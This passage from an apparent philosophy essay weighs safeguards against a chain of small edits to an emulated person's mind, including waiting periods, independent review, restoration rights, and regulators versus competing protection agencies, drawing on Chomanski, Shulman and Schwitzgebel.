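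| Waiting periods | Passing moods and panic | A settled wish produced by an earlier edit |
| Independent review | Pressure, missing facts and hidden plans | The reviewers' own interests and mistakes |
| A right to be restored | Changes the person regrets | Changes that prevent regret |

Making a large edit in stages is a good way to discover whether the procedure has damaged Ada's memory. But if the institute pauses after each stage only to ask whether she is happy to go on, it has recreated the chain of small edits. At every pause, the institute should also show her what she said at 0, much as Meier and D'Sa would show a patient the reasons she gave with her stimulator in the other setting.

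A three-month wait before each edit, like India's wait for replacing a psychiatric directive, would spread 40 edits over ten years. Ada's friends would have time to notice and say something. But Ada at 20 would probably still want the next edit after three months, because waiting wouldn't reverse the earlier ones.

Independent reviewers can miss the chain of edits if they consider one application at a time. At the twenty-seventh application, they would see a competent woman asking for a one-point change. They need her whole file and an instruction to measure the total change since before the first edit.

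A right to be restored is more useful early on. The restored Shriya has to retake her knitting course, and she finds that the earlier Shriya promised in July to lecture in China, which she dreads. Schwitzgebel thinks perhaps she should keep the promise if the backup is five months old, but maybe not if it is five years old. So restoring Ada late could also hurt other people, such as those she has made promises to.

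### Who should run the safeguards

Most of these safeguards need somebody outside the institute to keep the saved program, count the points and look at the file. Chomanski doubts that a public regulator, the obvious choice, would protect emulated people well. If making emulations brought money or prestige, interested parties would try to capture any licensing system. He cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. Research review boards may do better, but researchers lack workable criteria for judging how well the boards work. He also doubts that voters would know or care enough to correct a bad regulator.

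Chomanski's competing protection agencies would depend less on goodwill. Uploaded people would pay for protection out of their earnings, and each agency would have a reason to watch how its rivals treated their clients, because it could win over those who were neglected. Agencies might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use. Countries could compete similarly for uploaded taxpayers.

He admits that the proposal is schematic, and it compares the known failings of real regulators with an untried market. It also assumes that uploaded people can earn a decent income and leave. Shulman expects that in a perfectly competitive market, copying would push emulations' wages down to the cost of running them, which would leave nothing for protection. Leaving is also harder for a program than for a tenant, because Ada could move to another company's computers but would have to trust the institute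 not to keep a copy.

An edited client may never complain, either. For emulated animals, which can't hire an agency, Chomanski proposes letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. Something similar might help Ada, because a rival agency could sue over an unauthorized edit even though she was content. As Chomanski notes, plaintiffs would then profit from abuse, so other institutions, perhaps liability insurers, would have to limit the temptation. The institute should pay the damages, and winning the case shouldn't entitle anyone to edit Ada again.

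Competition between agencies makes fixed limits hard to keep. Ada at 0 hires an agency to stop the edits at 2. Ada at 2 wants to go to 4, so she dismisses it and hires one with a more relaxed policy. The freedom to leave protects her from a bad agency, but it also lets her escape the limit, and agencies that agree to move limits will attract clients who want them moved. To prevent this, every agency would have to honour limits set with a previous one. Someone would have to enforce that rule, which would bring back some of the central power that Chomanski wanted to avoid.
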